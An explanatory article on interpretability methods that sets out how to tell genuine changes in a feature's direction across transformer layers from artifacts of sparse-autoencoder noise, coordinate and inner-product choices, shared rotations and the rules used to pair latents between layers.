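# How to tell real feature drift across transformer layers from artifacts of dictionary learning and basis choice

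## What it means for a feature's direction to change between layers

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. It updates these vectors in a series of layers before it predicts the next token. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the vectors represent, often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors. The further a vector lies along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the feature.

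Researchers usually look for these directions one layer at a time, and the direction they find for French at one layer often differs from the one they find a few layers later. The feature's direction may really have changed between those layers, but the difference can also come from the tool that found the directions, the coordinates used to measure the angle between them, or a second feature that is active alongside the first.

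### Why a direction should stay put

The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks that act on it: an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it, so that, up to a change of indices, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the update as

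$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_{l+1}(h_l) + \mathrm{MLP}_{l+1}(h'_{l+1})$$

where $h'$ is the stream after the attention block has added its output. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that for any one input comes close to a linear map, and which the neighbouring weights can mostly absorb.

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the token's starting vector plus every block output so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) inferred in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information persists in its subspace unless a later layer deletes it. They also saw hints of deletion. For example, some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and these neurons therefore subtract the direction they respond to.

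The same sum shows what it takes to turn a direction. Let $\delta_l$ be the average vector on French tokens minus the average vector on other tokens, at layer $l$. Since the update is an addition,

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + (\text{mean block output on French} - \text{mean block output on the rest}).$$

If the blocks write the same thing on average in both cases, the bracket is zero and the direction doesn't move, however much else they write. It turns only if some block's output depends on whether the text is French, and only if that dependence points somewhere other than along $\delta_l$. So no change is the default, and an observed change calls for an explanation. (In practice the bracket is probably never quite zero. A block that promotes French words as next tokens writes something correlated with French, and $\delta$ then picks up consequences of the feature along with the feature.)

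Cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$, is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.017 in the 7-billion-parameter model studied in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026). A cosine of 0.5 is therefore well above chance but still far from "the same direction", and values like that are common. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions, which are vectors that experimenters add to the stream to push behaviour one way, across layers. In all four models, the absolute cosine was about 0.5 between versions two layers apart and close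 to the random level at eight layers apart. One construction, labelled risk-persona, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart.

### Where the directions come from

If researchers already have a concept in mind, they can get a direction from labelled examples, as with $\delta$ above. To find features nobody has listed in advance, they mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active units out of many. Each unit is a latent. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer transformer, an encoder computes how active each latent is,

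$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)_i,$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a decoder rebuilds the input as $x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and all the decoder directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most latents at zero on any given token. Dictionaries are usually much larger than the space they describe: Bricken and colleagues went from 512 latents to 131,072 for a layer of 512 neurons.

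Minimizing that loss does not guarantee that a latent matches one feature of the model, and two SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different latents for the same layer. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several layers at once. Each of its latents has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each layer.

### Three meanings of "the same feature"

A feature drifts if its direction changes between layers. Showing this requires a way to decide whether two layers contain the same feature, and three appear in the literature.

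One criterion for treating features at different layers as the same feature is that they have the same direction. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) pooled the vectors from all layers of a 12-layer BERT model and fitted a single dictionary to them, $x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon$. The columns of $\Phi$, called transformer factors, are the same at every layer, and only the activations $\alpha$ vary. The cosine between a factor at layer 2 and the same factor at layer 9 is therefore always 1, so this criterion rules out drift by definition.

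Any change the model makes to the feature then has to show up in something other than its direction. One of their factors responds to the word "left". At layer 0 its average activation is no higher for the verb ("he left") than for other senses, but by layer 4 its activations for the verb are almost entirely separate from the rest. The direction is the same at both layers, while the set of inputs that activate it has changed. They also plotted the strength of each factor by layer, and took the smooth curves to mean that the network carries early features to the end with slowly decaying weight and no change in direction. But a feature that turned by a few degrees per layer could produce much the same curve, since its projection onto a fixed direction would also fall off smoothly.

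A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it activates on the same data points, whereas Yun's approach requires it to have the same direction (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024). A crosscoder feature's direction can therefore change between layers. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) also matches latents by activation when it compares checkpoints of a model in training, arguing that a latent's identity lies in which tokens it fires on, not in the direction it writes. Matching descriptions don't establish that two latents fire on the same tokens. For example, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a latent automatically labelled "words related to coffee" activated, among coffee terms, only for "frappuccino" and "arabica".

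The activation test wrongly merges features that always occur together. If a later block writes a second French signal on exactly the tokens that already carried the first, the test counts the two signals as one feature that has moved.

The remaining option is to count two features as the same if they have the same effect on later computation. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, first by their activations and then by their logit weights, which are how much each latent raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. One pair had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-weight correlation. Both latents fire on an abbreviated journal name in citations, and both predict the full stop that comes next. Their other weights were on tokens that were already implausible in that context, so differences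 there had little effect on the model's predictions. When Bricken and colleagues instead weighted each activation by its effect on the token that actually came next, the resulting correlations mostly agreed with the activation correlations.

So effects are a reasonable test when measured on actual inputs, but a poor one if they are expected to have a fixed direction in output space. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes latents that help copy an earlier item from the prompt. The same latent can make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Of 239 latents of this general sort, 159 had no definable geometry in their downstream effects.

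The activation test is the main test for drift because it takes little compute and doesn't presuppose the answer. It can't show whether the later copy of a feature is computed from the earlier one, so that question requires the test of effects.

### Seven ways to get a cosine of 0.6

Suppose an SAE at layer 8 has a French latent with decoder direction $u = (1, 0)$, and an SAE at layer 10 has a French latent with decoder direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The coordinates describe one plane of a much larger space. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6, an angle of 53°. There are at least seven possible explanations for that angle.

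The first is that the model writes the feature again along another axis. On French tokens, the stream at layer 8 contains (1, 0). The MLP of layer 9 responds to that component and adds (0, 1.33). The stream now contains (1, 1.33), which has length 1.67 and points along (0.6, 0.8). This is drift in the strict sense, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that something like it caused the drifting directions in their crosscoder. The old component is still there and the vector has grown, so this isn't a pure rotation, which would preserve length. Such growth is normal. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models and found that the length of the whole stream grew by a factor of 1.74 over the last few layers.

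A later block can also compute the feature again. In this case, the layer 9 MLP does not use (1, 0), but adds the same (0, 1.33) based on accents and function words represented elsewhere in the stream. Every vector and cosine at both layers is the same as in the relay case, so only an intervention can distinguish the two. If an experimenter erases the (1, 0) component before layer 9, the French feature disappears in the relay case but is still present as (0, 1.33) if layer 9 recomputes it.

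Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, make this distinction with a linear map from the earlier stream to the later one, and call features either transported or synthesised. But a feature can also be partly carried forward and partly new. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for latents that depend jointly on an earlier latent and on what the MLP adds. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, they found 38,125 such combinations where removing the MLP's part had a strong effect. In 88.0% of them, neither of the two inputs had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the resulting latent.

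The remaining five accounts need no change in the model at all.

The simplest cause of an apparent change is dictionary noise. Suppose the true direction is (1, 0) at both layers, and each SAE's estimate has a cosine of 0.775 with it. Independent errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the two estimates is about 0.775², or 0.6. A second SAE trained at layer 8 would also agree with the first layer-8 SAE at only about 0.6, which shows that the gap comes from noise. This same-layer agreement is the noise floor. Noise also lowers the measured cosine when the drift is real. If the true cosine between layers is 0.8 and SAEs trained on the same layer agree at 0.75, the measured cosine between layers is again about 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75).

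In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Layer 10 might have a latent for French news at (0.6, 0.8) and another for French conversation at (0.6, −0.8). Each has a cosine of 0.6 with the old French direction, (1, 0), and their average points along it. In absorption, a related effect, a specific latent takes on part of a general feature's direction, and the general latent fails to activate where it should. If a latent for "Paris" has its own component of (0, 0.8) and absorbs 0.6 of the French direction, it also lies at (0.6, 0.8).

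Shrinkage is a less obvious cause of apparent direction changes because it acts on lengths. The sparsity penalty pushes activations and, in crosscoders, decoder norms below what the data warrant. Shortening a vector doesn't turn it, but an error of the same size turns a shorter vector further. For example, a decoder vector of (1, 0.2), where the 0.2 is error, has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with (1, 0). If shrinkage cuts the first coordinate to 0.15 and leaves the error unchanged, the cosine similarity falls to 0.6.

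It's also possible that the layer-10 dictionary does contain a latent at (1, 0), but the matching rule paired the French latent with a different one, perhaps a latent for Romance languages in general that has a similar label. In that case, the 0.6 accurately measures the angle between two different features.

The last possible explanation is the choice of coordinates. Suppose the standard deviation of activations is four times as large along the second axis as along the first. Rescaling the axes to equal variance turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.2) and raises its cosine with (1, 0) from 0.6 to 0.95. This removes most of the measured drift without changing the model or the dictionaries.

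### What a claim of drift has to specify

To check a claim such as "the French feature rotates by 53°", a reader needs to know which feature it refers to and which of the three tests was used to show that the two layers share it. The reader also needs to know the layers, the point within the layer and preferably the relative depth, since layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B and 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B. The spacing between the layers matters too. Gangloff found that the cosines between layers fall into three blocks, with boundaries at roughly 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models, so a pair of layers on either side of a boundary should have a lower cosine than a pair within one block.

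The measured change in direction also depends on the estimator, the procedure that produced the two directions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports a mean cosine of only 0.285 between the start and end of the layers in which a concept forms, across 493 concept-model pairs. Henry computes each direction separately at its own layer, as a difference of averages, and notes that the "rotation" is a difference between independent readings, not an observed motion. Henry also takes absolute values, so a complete reversal would register as no rotation. Someone using another estimator on the same models could get quite different numbers without either researcher having made a mistake. Showing that a probe can read the feature accurately at both layers does little to resolve this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that feature values can be decodable even when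 the dictionary that generated them cannot be identified.

Any claim about a change in a feature's direction has to specify the inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into an angle. As the rescaling example shows, the choice of inner product can move the answer from 0.6 to 0.95.

The claim also needs a null, the cosine we would expect if nothing had happened to this feature in particular. A cosine of 1 is usually the wrong null. In Oskin's models, the whole set of concept directions turns by about 29° from each layer to the next, which gives a cosine of 0.87. A single rotation fitted to the token stream, not to the concepts, predicts the concepts' new positions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they don't move. Gangloff measured cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers for mathematical concepts in much larger models, and got the same figures for pseudo-concepts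 made from randomly chosen texts. Two turns of 29° would reduce the cosine to 0.53 if they were in the same plane and to 0.76 if they were in unrelated planes. The French latent's cosine of 0.6 between layers 8 and 10 is within that range.

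## Choosing coordinates and an inner product before measuring angles

A cosine of 0.6 between the French directions at layers 8 and 10 is meaningful only if each coordinate means the same thing at both layers and the dot product weights the coordinates sensibly. Within a single transformer, the skip connection (the path that carries the residual stream past each block) keeps the coordinates consistent. But using the dot product is a choice, and so is counting movement shared by all features as drift.

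### Which changes of basis leave the model intact

It's possible to rotate the whole residual stream of a transformer without changing its output. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for models that use RMSNorm, a step before each block that divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or a reflection, and write vectors as rows. The new weights are

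$$\tilde W_{\text{embd}} = W_{\text{embd}}Q, \quad \tilde W_{\text{in}}^{\ell} = Q^\top W_{\text{in}}^{\ell}, \quad \tilde W_{\text{out}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{out}}^{\ell}Q, \quad \tilde W_{\text{head}} = Q^\top W_{\text{head}}.$$

The embedding matrix now writes rotated vectors. Each block undoes the rotation when it reads the stream and applies it again when it writes, and the output head also undoes it. RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

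Most models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain after normalising, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. Multiplying the gains into the next block's input weights before rotating avoids this and leaves every vector in the stream unchanged. LayerNorm needs one more step than RMSNorm because it also subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, which sets the all-ones direction apart from the others, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the output weights of the earlier blocks, which changes the stream only by removing a component that no block could use.

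If the RMSNorm gains stay in place, fewer changes of basis are exact. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that when these gains distinguish all the coordinates, the only exact changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.

None of this affects the angle between directions from different layers. The same $Q$ applies at every layer, so $(uQ)\cdot(vQ) = u \cdot v$, and the French directions have a cosine of 0.6 in every rotated copy of the model.

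Rotating each layer separately would change the measured drift. If we could turn layer 10 back by 53° and leave layer 8 alone, the French direction would be (1, 0) at both layers and the drift would disappear. But each block adds its output to the stream it received, so the output and the stream have to be in the same frame. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to express the stream at each block in its own principal components (the directions of greatest variance). These weren't aligned from block to block, so they had to insert an extra matrix $Q_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell$ into the skip connections, which they could not fold into the existing weights. Oskin applied a fixed 90° rotation midway through a finished 12-layer model without such a correction, and the model's final state ended up 83° away from the direction that the output layer reads.

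An analyst shouldn't reduce each layer to its own principal components and then compare coordinates, because that amounts to rotating each layer separately, which can create or erase drift.

### Two training runs have unrelated frames

Two separately trained models have no skip connection between them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a model with six layers and a 512-dimensional stream, trained from different seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the activations of the others. Its explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the output of layer 2 onward.

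McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each layer and applied the same SAE to the rotated vectors. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Oskin found a similar result in 12-layer models. After two seeds were aligned by their output weights, their concept directions were 89.7° apart on average, compared with 91.4° for random orientations.

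McCann's mean best-match cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between decoder directions from different seeds is hard to reconcile with this account. McCann interprets it as aligned decoders whose encoders read from a rotated frame, but a random rotation should scramble the decoder directions too. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the best match for an unrelated direction has a cosine of only about 0.18. The agreement could be this high if the SAEs started from the same random weights and changed little in training, but McCann doesn't report the initialisation. The failed and restored reconstructions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the cosine between decoders.

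The same caution applies between layers of one model. A high decoder cosine means little if the layer-8 dictionary can't reconstruct layer-10 activations. Good reconstruction also doesn't show which latents correspond. After McCann's rotation, the average correlation between a latent's activations on the two models was only 0.25 to 0.44.

### How the inner product changes the answer

The ordinary dot product gives every coordinate equal weight. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows how much depends on that. If we multiply a network's hidden vectors by an invertible matrix $D$ and multiply the weights that read them by $D^{-1}$, the output stays the same. In terms of the old vectors, this replaces the dot product $u \cdot v$ with $u^\top D^\top D\,v$, and the new cosine is

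$$\frac{(Du)\cdot(Dv)}{\|Du\|\,\|Dv\|}.$$

When Cain did this to a small digit classifier, its predictions didn't change, but the cosines between hidden vectors shifted by 0.13 on average. In an image classifier, a $D$ that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of the vectors.

A transformer's residual stream has less freedom than this. RMSNorm divides by the ordinary length, and a $D$ that stretches some directions changes that length by a different factor for each token, so no fixed adjustment to the later weights fully restores the function. Cain tested neither normalisation nor skip connections. The ordinary angle may still be the wrong measure for transformers, because the blocks read the stream through weight matrices that amplify some directions and nearly ignore others. Two directions 53° apart might therefore have almost the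 same effect on everything downstream.

A common alternative is whitening, which sets $D = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. After whitening, activations vary equally in every direction. In the French example, the standard deviation along the second axis is four times that along the first, so whitening divides the second coordinate by 4. The table gives the cosines for the French direction and for a second feature that doesn't move.

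| Coordinates | Moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) | Stays at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original at both layers | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Second axis divided by 4 at both layers | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Second axis divided by 4 at the later layer only | 0.95 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the feature that didn't move looks less stable than the one that did. Whitening each layer with its own covariance can cause this. Whitening both directions with one covariance, pooled over both layers, fixes it.

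The rule also differs for probes, which are weight vectors that read a feature out of the stream. Probe weights are multiplied by $D^{-1}$, so their second coordinate is multiplied by 4, while that of a decoder direction is divided by 4. A probe at (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 3.2), and its cosine with (1, 0) falls to 0.18. The same pair of vectors therefore has a cosine of 0.95 if they are decoder directions and 0.18 if they are probes, so comparing a probe at one layer with a decoder direction at another is a bad idea.

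Whitening magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, along with any estimation error there. In Cain's digit classifier, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one. A small error in a decoder direction could then largely determine its angle after whitening.

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another option for language models, the causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, perpendicular. In Oskin's summary, they show that the geometry of concept directions is well-posed only under this inner product. They estimate it from the vectors that the output layer uses to score words, so it is a natural choice near the end of the network. The case for using it in the middle layers is weaker, because the output layer mostly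 doesn't read the content written there. In Oskin's models, attention blocks wrote in directions 75° to 96° from the final prediction at every depth, and MLP blocks wrote at about 85° until the last four layers.

A middle layer probably has no single correct inner product, so a claim of drift is more convincing if it holds under both the ordinary dot product and a shared whitening. If the cosine similarity is 0.60 under the dot product and 0.95 after whitening, the feature has moved along an axis where activations vary so much that the movement is small by comparison, and readers should be told this.

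### Means, lengths and a few large coordinates

Activation vectors usually share a large average component, which can swamp a cosine. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. A difference between two class averages already cancels this component, and an SAE can put it in the bias $b_d$. Raw activations need explicit centering, separately at each layer. (This average runs over tokens. The one that LayerNorm subtracts runs over the coordinates of a single vector.)

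Vector length matters less for angles, since multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, but it can skew a whitening shared across layers. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) found that when GPT-2 was given random tokens, the average vector at the last layer was about 110 times as long as at layer 0. If vectors at layer 10 are three times as long as those at layer 8, they contribute nine times as much to a pooled covariance, so the shared whitening mostly reflects layer 10. Dividing all of a layer's vectors by their typical length fixes this without changing any angle.

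As the residual stream grows, a feature can also keep its direction but lose influence. If the French component stays at (1, 0) while the rest of the stream becomes ten times as long, then after normalisation the next block receives that component at about a tenth of its former strength.

A feature's direction can change a lot between layers even when the residual stream as a whole changes little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers. The stream as a whole therefore changes slowly there. But suppose the stream has length 50 and its French component has length 1. A write of (0, 1.33) is less than 3% of the stream's length, but it turns the French direction by 53°.

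Some streams also have a few coordinates with very large values. Suppose both French directions gain a third coordinate of 3, giving (1, 0, 3) and (0.6, 0.8, 3). Their cosine rises from 0.60 to 0.96, which nearly hides the drift. Rotating the model doesn't help, because a rotation spreads the large values over many coordinates but leaves every cosine unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove such outliers before storing models at 4-bit precision.

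A better check is deflation, which removes the few directions of greatest variance and measures again. Oskin used it when training models to adopt a chosen set of axes. Because a simple measure of success would have given a nearly perfect score to a model that only inflated one direction along one axis, Oskin used a measure without that flaw and confirmed that the result held after removing the top five directions. For drift, the analyst should remove the same directions from both layers, since removing different ones would put the layers in different coordinate systems again, as whitening each layer separately does.

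### Fitting a rotation shared by all features

Besides measuring how far a direction moves, we need to know how much of that movement is specific to it. The usual tool is an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which finds the single rotation that best maps one layer's activations onto another's.

Let the rows of $X$ be the activations for a set of tokens at layer 8, and the rows of $Y$ the activations for the same tokens at layer 10. After centering both, the fit minimises the total squared error over all orthogonal matrices:

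$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|XR - Y\|_F^2, \qquad X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top \;\Rightarrow\; R = UV^\top.$$

The second part is a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into orthogonal matrices $U$ and $V$ and a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ (not a covariance here). Discarding $\Sigma$ removes the stretching and keeps the rotation. *RCPU* (2025) notes that the result may include a reflection and that a single scale factor can be added. The analyst then maps the French direction $u$ from layer 8 to $uR$ and compares it with $v$ from layer 10.

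Correcting for $R$ can raise or lower the cosine. Suppose $R$ takes (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The cosine with (0.6, 0.8) then rises from the raw 0.60 to 0.99, so the French direction moved almost exactly as the rest of the stream did. If $R$ instead turns (1, 0, 0) by 29° into a third dimension, to (0.88, 0, 0.48), the cosine with (0.6, 0.8, 0) falls from 0.60 to 0.53, so the French direction's own movement is larger than it appeared before the correction.

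It's important to fit $R$ without the features under study. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters and can map any direction onto any other, so fitting it to the French pair would always give a cosine of 1. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) fits its rotations on part of the training data and applies them to separate validation data. For drift, it would be sensible to leave French text out of the fit as well.

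Oskin's R² of 0.93 for concept directions, under a rotation fitted only to the token stream, passes this test. Each fit used about 250,000 token vectors, and R² was between 0.933 and 0.938 in every model measured. If we read R² as one minus the squared distance between unit vectors, the average turn of 29° gives an R² of 0.75 when we assume the directions don't move, close to Oskin's 0.76. On the same reading, 0.93 leaves an angle of about 15° for a typical concept. So the shared rotation accounts for roughly 70% of the squared movement, and the rest is either particular to the concepts or noise in estimating them.

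Oskin also explains where the rotation comes from. If the best linear description of what a layer writes is $w \approx Ah$, the shared turn is the orthogonal part of $I + A$. A symmetric $A$ would stretch the stream without turning it. In the trained models, the norm of the antisymmetric part (the square root of its summed squared entries) was 67.5% to 68.7% of the norm of $A$, compared with 70.6% for a random matrix. The turn therefore needs no special mechanism. (This linear response can also serve as a causal prediction of where one direction should go, but that takes interventions to test.)

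These models all had 125 million parameters and the same architecture. The evidence from larger models is suggestive but less direct. Gangloff's pseudo-concepts, made from random texts, moved between adjacent layers as much as real concepts did, as a shared rotation would cause them to. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) studied models including Llama 3.1 8B. According to Oskin, it found that rotation dominates the local linear response of early layers, while the response of late layers is closer to symmetric. *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth* (Bhattacharya and Kolli, 2026) applied Procrustes fits to six instruction-tuned models.

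Oskin reports that Bhattacharya and Kolli caution against overinterpreting the size of their rotations. Two unrelated orthogonal matrices in $d$ dimensions differ by about $\sqrt{2d}$ in total, and a poorly determined fit can approach that value. At $d = 768$ it is 39, whereas a uniform 29° turn gives 13.9. The problem is worst in directions where the activations hardly vary, because the data there barely constrain the rotation but the formula returns one anyway. A rare feature might lie mostly in such directions, so the fit should at least be stable when repeated on different text.

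Near the end of the network, the model adds the answer as new content rather than rotating earlier content into it. Between layers 8 and 11 of Oskin's models, the best-fitting rotation of the token vectors captured only 38% of the change, and 64% of the final state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. When Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers as a control, the method captured 100% of the change, so it can detect rotations. On average, the predicted token took the lead for good at layer 9.2, and the last few MLP blocks contributed almost all of its score.

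This is compatible with the figure of 0.93, which concerns the arrangement of concept directions across one layer, while 38% concerns whole token vectors across several. Given the 38% figure, though, a late feature whose direction has swung toward the output vocabulary may have gained a new component, even if its neighbours turned rigidly.

### Whether a shared turn counts as drift

Within a finished model, the skip connection fixes how layer 8's coordinates relate to layer 10's, so a shared turn between them is a change the blocks have written into the stream, not just a change of coordinates. Oskin calls the frame a free gauge, meaning that its choice makes no difference to what the model computes, but that freedom applies between models, where different training runs do settle on unrelated frames.

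Whether to count the shared rotation as drift depends on the claim. It should count for someone who wants to reuse a layer-8 steering vector at layer 10, because the old vector will point 53° away from the feature's new direction. It should not count as evidence that the model changes how it represents French if thousands of unrelated directions rotated along with the French one. The clearest report gives both the raw cosine and the cosine after correcting for the shared rotation, and uses "feature-specific drift" only for the change that remains after that correction.

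### Affine maps explain more and can hide the drift

A rotation preserves lengths and the angles between features. An affine map, $h' \approx Ah + c$, doesn't have to, and it will usually fit better. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted such maps between selected layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B by regularised least squares on 500,000 tokens. The maps explained a large share of the variance at the later layer, though less as the gap between layers grew. Poduval and colleagues then trained each later SAE only on the remainder,

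$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A h_{\text{earlier}} + c),$$

so that it would learn what was new at its layer and not relearn what an earlier layer already predicted.

This made the dictionaries less repetitive. With 80 active latents per token in Pythia-1.4B, the average cosine between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.222 to 0.189. These SAEs reconstructed less of the raw activations than ordinary SAEs, but the model's predictions degraded less when Poduval and colleagues substituted reconstructions at all four selected layers, each computed from clean activations. In Gemma-2-9B, they degraded predictions roughly half as much as ordinary SAEs even when errors could build up from layer to layer. Ordinary SAEs usually did better on a test of removing a spurious attribute while keeping useful information.

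For someone studying drift, the trouble is that the map also predicts the change they are looking for. In the relay case, layer 9 reads the French component (1, 0) and adds (0, 1.33). With vectors as columns, the map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.33 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

takes (1, 0) exactly to (1, 1.33). The remainder is zero, although the feature has turned by 53°. The same thing happens if layer 9 computes the second signal afresh from accents and function words, provided that signal always accompanies the first one in the calibration text. A shared rotation could hide the turn only if the rest of the stream turned in the same way.

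A good affine fit is also not enough to predict how the layer would respond if its input were changed. Oskin compared the best linear predictor of a layer's output with the layer's average local slope (its response to small input changes) and found a cosine of only 0.44 between them on real activations. The cosine was 0.98 on artificial Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance. The predictor and the slope differ on real activations because the layer is nonlinear and those activations are not Gaussian.

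Poduval and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor stronger than theirs might remove information useful for interpretation. Their affine map can already remove information needed to study drift. A latent that an SAE finds in the remainder is good evidence of content that the earlier layer doesn't linearly predict. But the absence of a French feature from the remainder isn't evidence that the French direction stayed the same, because the map can also predict a feature whose direction has changed.

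## Pairing features across layers without deciding the answer in advance

The 53° angle between the French directions at layers 8 and 10 is drift only if the two latents represent the same feature. Latent numbering is arbitrary in separately trained SAEs, so latent 500 at layer 8 need not correspond to latent 500 at layer 10, and the analyst needs a rule for pairing latents across layers. Several common rules pair latents whose directions are close, which is a problem for studying drift because that closeness is what the analyst wants to measure.

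### Pairing by decoder direction

The simplest rule takes the decoder direction $f$ of a latent at one layer and finds the latent at the other layer whose direction has the highest cosine with it. With all directions scaled to length 1, the match is

$$j = \arg\max_k \; f \cdot d_k .$$

Matching each latent to the one with the closest direction at the other layer requires only the SAE weights, not text, and lets several latents share a match. This method relies on coordinates meaning the same thing at both layers, which the skip connection ensures within one model. It also relies on the feature's new direction being closer to its old one than any other latent's direction is.

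In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used this rule on Gemma 2 2B to build flow graphs, which trace a feature back through the layers. For each latent in the stream after a layer, they found the highest cosine with the latents of each of three other SAEs, trained on the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. They call a feature translated if it has a high cosine only with a latent from the earlier stream, processed if it also has one with a latent from the attention or MLP output, and newborn if it has one only with a latent from those outputs.

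A feature that rotates far enough looks newborn under this scheme. In the relay case, the layer-10 direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the old direction and 0.8 with (0, 1), the direction the MLP wrote. The French feature counts as processed if "high" means above 0.5, but as newborn if it means above 0.7, even though the MLP produced the new component by reading the old one.

Laptev and colleagues tested their matches causally. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed a latent's matched predecessors and checked whether the latent switched off. Removing the nearest predecessor switched it off much more often than removing a random one of the five nearest, so decoder cosine carries information about where a feature came from. But they tested only predecessors they had already selected by cosine, so the experiment can't show how many real predecessors this selection missed.

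*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one latent in the other. It searches for the reordering of one dictionary that minimises the total squared distance between paired vectors. For vectors of length 1, this also maximises the total cosine similarity, since $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,a\cdot b$.

One-to-one assignment can correct a mistake that the nearest-direction rule makes. Suppose both layers have a French latent and a Romance-languages latent. The layer-8 French direction has a cosine of 0.6 with French at layer 10 and 0.7 with Romance languages. The layer-8 Romance direction has cosines of 0.5 and 0.9 with the same two latents. The nearest-direction rule pairs French with Romance languages. One-to-one assignment chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine, so it matches both latents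 correctly, with a total of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 against 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 for the swapped pairing. But every latent must have a partner. If the layer-10 dictionary has no French latent, SAE Match still pairs the layer-8 French latent with some other latent. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match.

The choice between the two rules hardly matters within a single layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that both rules matched almost the same set of latents for SAEs trained from different seeds, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 is identical. The difference is probably larger between layers, because more latents lack a true partner.

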